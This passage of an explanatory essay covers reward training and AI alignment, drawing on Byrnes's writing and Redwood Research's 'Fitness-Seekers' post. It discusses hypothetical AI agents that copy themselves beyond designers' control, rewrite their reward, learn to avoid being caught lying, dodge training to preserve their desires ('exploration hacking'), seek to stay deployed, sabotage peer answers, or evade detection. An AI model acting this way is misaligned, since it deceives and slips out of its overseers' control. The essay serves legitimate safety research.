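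If Turner is right, complete agreement between an actor and its critic isn't a good target, because an actor that sought out whatever its critic scored highest would also seek out the critic's errors. The ordinary actors described in earlier sections are only shaped by past scores, so they keep old mistakes but have no motive to fool the critic.

### When the agent plans with its critic

Byrnes mostly writes about a type of AI that nobody has built yet. It would learn a model of the world, use it to make plans, and choose between them with a learned critic. He thinks the human brain works roughly this way. In *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he explains that such an agent checks its plans against the critic because the reward arrives only after it has acted. If the critic is mistaken, the agent's values are therefore mistaken too.

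Suppose the critic scores a plan at 5, but carrying it out would bring a reward of −100. After the agent carries it out, the critic error is −105, and the critic will score similar plans lower in future. This correction is good enough for most plans, but it comes too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself onto a computer outside its designers' control or to rewrite its own reward function.

Byrnes cites people who refuse addictive drugs as evidence that the critic prevails over the reward function when the two conflict. Some people even change the reward to suit the critic. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects.

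This puts Byrnes closer to Herd than to the commenter who located values in the actor. He also argues that what an agent wants is separate from how it behaves. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been. The desire exists in his brain and may affect what he does one day, but no record of his past behaviour would reveal it.

Although Byrnes locates desires in the critic, he thinks the reward function matters most, because the critic keeps learning from it. If designers raised the critic's score for helping people, but helping brought no reward and led to nothing else of value, the score would soon fall back. *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, a summary of Byrnes's longer account, traces even compassion and a sense of justice to the reward function, directly or indirectly.

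Another commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that the reward function is only a starting point, and that people may have to teach an AI the way they raise a child. Byrnes agreed that the training environment matters, but he thinks no environment can make up for a bad reward function. He pointed out that identical twins have similar personalities even when they grow up in different families in the same country.

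Byrnes doesn't know of a reward function that is good enough. If the reward depends on human feedback, an agent could get more reward by kidnapping the families of the people who give the feedback. A reward function meant to punish lying punishes only the lies that someone detects, so the agent may learn to avoid getting caught. In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he predicts that a plan of this kind would produce an AI that cooperates only while cooperation serves its own interests.

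*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that if training stops updating the critic too soon, the agent may keep a goal its designers never intended, but if the updates continue, the agent's desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its loopholes. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at a certain point probably won't help, because the agent may learn the wrong desire first. For example, it might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught is closely tied to people's visible annoyance.

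Designers could instead block only some updates. Byrnes suspects that human compassion works partly like this. In his theory, the brain updates its ability to recognise other people's feelings only when those people are present. People therefore don't learn to stop caring about an absent friend just because the friend's suffering has no consequences for them. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has shown that the mechanism would work in a machine.

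In 2023, Byrnes proposed a plan very similar to Herd's button. Designers would find the concept of human flourishing in the system, make it a very strong desire, and prevent later updates from weakening it or creating a stronger one. He has since become more pessimistic about the plan because concepts change as a system learns. Suppose the system could persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to abandon their faith. Doing so would fit some associations of "flourishing" and conflict with others. A person would think about the case from several angles and notice how they felt about it. The system has no human reward function to guide it, so its decision might look bizarre to people.

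The commenter who described the history of slavery was less worried, because models such as Claude Opus already reason well about unusual moral cases. Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learned by imitating people. But science fiction has already covered many of the strange cases people use to test them, and he expects reinforcement learning to influence later systems more.

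### Disagreement as a safeguard and as a hazard

An actor can keep a system from taking control of its own reward signal by avoiding an action that the reward would reinforce. Suppose the can-collecting robot could edit its can counter to give itself a reward of 1,000. It has never done this, and it strongly prefers collecting cans. A critic that had learned from the edit would score editing above everything else, so the robot collects cans only because its actor doesn't choose the action that such a critic would score highest.

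If this protection rests on habit alone, a single accidental edit could reverse the robot's preference, as finding ten cans on the shortcut did.

An agent that understands its own training can protect its current desires more reliably. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", or staying out of situations that would change one's desires. He expects capable AI systems to do this by default whenever they care about the distant future. For example, a man who has spent years trying to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that would make him perfectly content with the world as it is, because he would then stop trying.

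Avoidance protects an agent's good desires from being corrupted, but it also keeps training from correcting bad ones. If the CoinRun agent had understood how training worked and had wanted to go on running right, it would have had a reason to avoid levels with a coin in the middle. A critic that learned from other agents' attempts at those levels could then score the coin correctly, but this agent's actor would almost never do anything that the critic's feedback could reinforce. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls a similar behaviour "exploration hacking".

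If training continues, how long the avoidance lasts depends first on how often the agent enters the situation by accident. The table gives the chance that it never does.

| Chance of entering in each episode | Never in 10,000 episodes | Never in 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 90% |

These figures assume a constant chance of taking the avoided action, but that chance may change. If the critic scores the action below average, the actor's updates will make it rarer. Updates in other situations could instead make it more likely, because the network shares weights between situations. Designers can bypass the agent's choice by starting some episodes inside the situation it avoids, but only if they know which situation that is. One visit may not be enough, particularly with a small step size.

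Byrnes thinks that animals usually keep learning and that desires rarely get permanently stuck. He discusses one exception, in which a prediction causes the reaction it predicts. Suppose someone's critic estimates that a harmless garden spider is worth −8, and the estimate triggers fear worth −8. The critic error is −8 − (−8) = 0, so the fear can last through thousands of harmless spiders. The dogs that escaped by jumping, in contrast, got a positive error from each safe jump, so their fear faded. According to Byrnes, correcting a fear like the spider one may require carefully designed exposure therapy.

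Some aversions come with no desire to keep them. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagined walking to work through a passage that smells bad. Someone who dislikes the smell would happily wear a mask that filters it out, because the dislike is only a reaction to the smell. An AI system with a similar reaction against deceiving people might find a way to deceive them that didn't trigger it. A goal about the future is more durable, because losing the goal would make that future less likely.

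Byrnes doesn't think that agents will always resist changes to their desires. People often expect their values to change as they get older, and many welcome it. An AI system might also want to be open to correction, and that desire could outweigh its reasons for protecting its other goals. Researchers have tried to design such a system, but a commenter on Byrnes's post noted that this had proved unexpectedly hard. The commenter doubted that a highly intelligent system would come to accept correction unless researchers found a design that worked.

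### Which motives does reward training select?

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 post, considers which motives would lead a model to behave in ways that training reinforces. A model might want reward, but it might also want something closely connected to it. The post calls all such models "fitness-seekers" and describes three idealised types:

- A reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward.
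- A return-seeker wants a high return for the single action it is taking now, even at the expense of its other actions.
- An influence-seeker wants developers to select and deploy it, even if that means giving up reward.

Fitness-seeking motives are simple and apply in every situation, so training could plausibly produce them. A schemer, which seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal of its own, has to do extra reasoning that training never requires. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might fade during training, leaving a fitness-seeker. It considers all this far from certain. It also mentions inoculation prompting as one way to make aligned motives fit the training better.

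The training algorithm affects which motive training favours. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, in which case a reward-seeker and a return-seeker behave identically. But PPO limits how much one update can change an action's probability, typically to about 20%. Suppose one action always has an advantage of 1, and another has an even chance of an advantage of 100 or −1. An agent that wanted the highest expected return would choose the second. But if all three results reach the limit, training raises the second action's probability only half the time and lowers it the other half, while it raises the first action's probability every time. Training would therefore favour an agent that chose the first.

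In GRPO, a model could also gain by harming the other answers in the same group. In the earlier group of eight, two answers passed and each beat the average by 0.75. If one of them made the other fail, it would beat the average by 0.875. A learned critic might create a similar incentive, because lowering the returns of similar attempts would also lower the estimate that later attempts have to beat.

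Developers might detect a reward-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They put the model in an isolated environment, truthfully offer it control of its weights and training, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would probably accept, even if it expected the developers to retire it afterwards. An influence-seeker would probably refuse in order to stay in use. A model that valued its task for its own sake, as Turner hopes, would also have no reason to accept. Both would pass up something their reward would reinforce, so developers can't tell from a refusal which one they have. A model may also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer.

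If developers keep training against whatever misbehaviour they detect, they may remove the reward-seekers and leave influence-seekers or schemers. Redwood Research describes a company racing its competitors as choosing between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training away the warning signs, and falling behind. It thinks a fitness-seeker's motives could also change when the model reflects on them. The goal "get reward" gives little guidance in unfamiliar situations, such as when the model has complete control of the reward process. If the model also has a weak long-term goal, that goal may come to dominate, because a long-term goal gives the model more reason to preserve it.

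Redwood Research's analysis is theoretical, and Redwood expects real models to have mixed motives. It recommends keeping some reliable checks out of training and investigating why a change in training improved the results, since a model can learn to avoid detection even when the checks were never part of its training.
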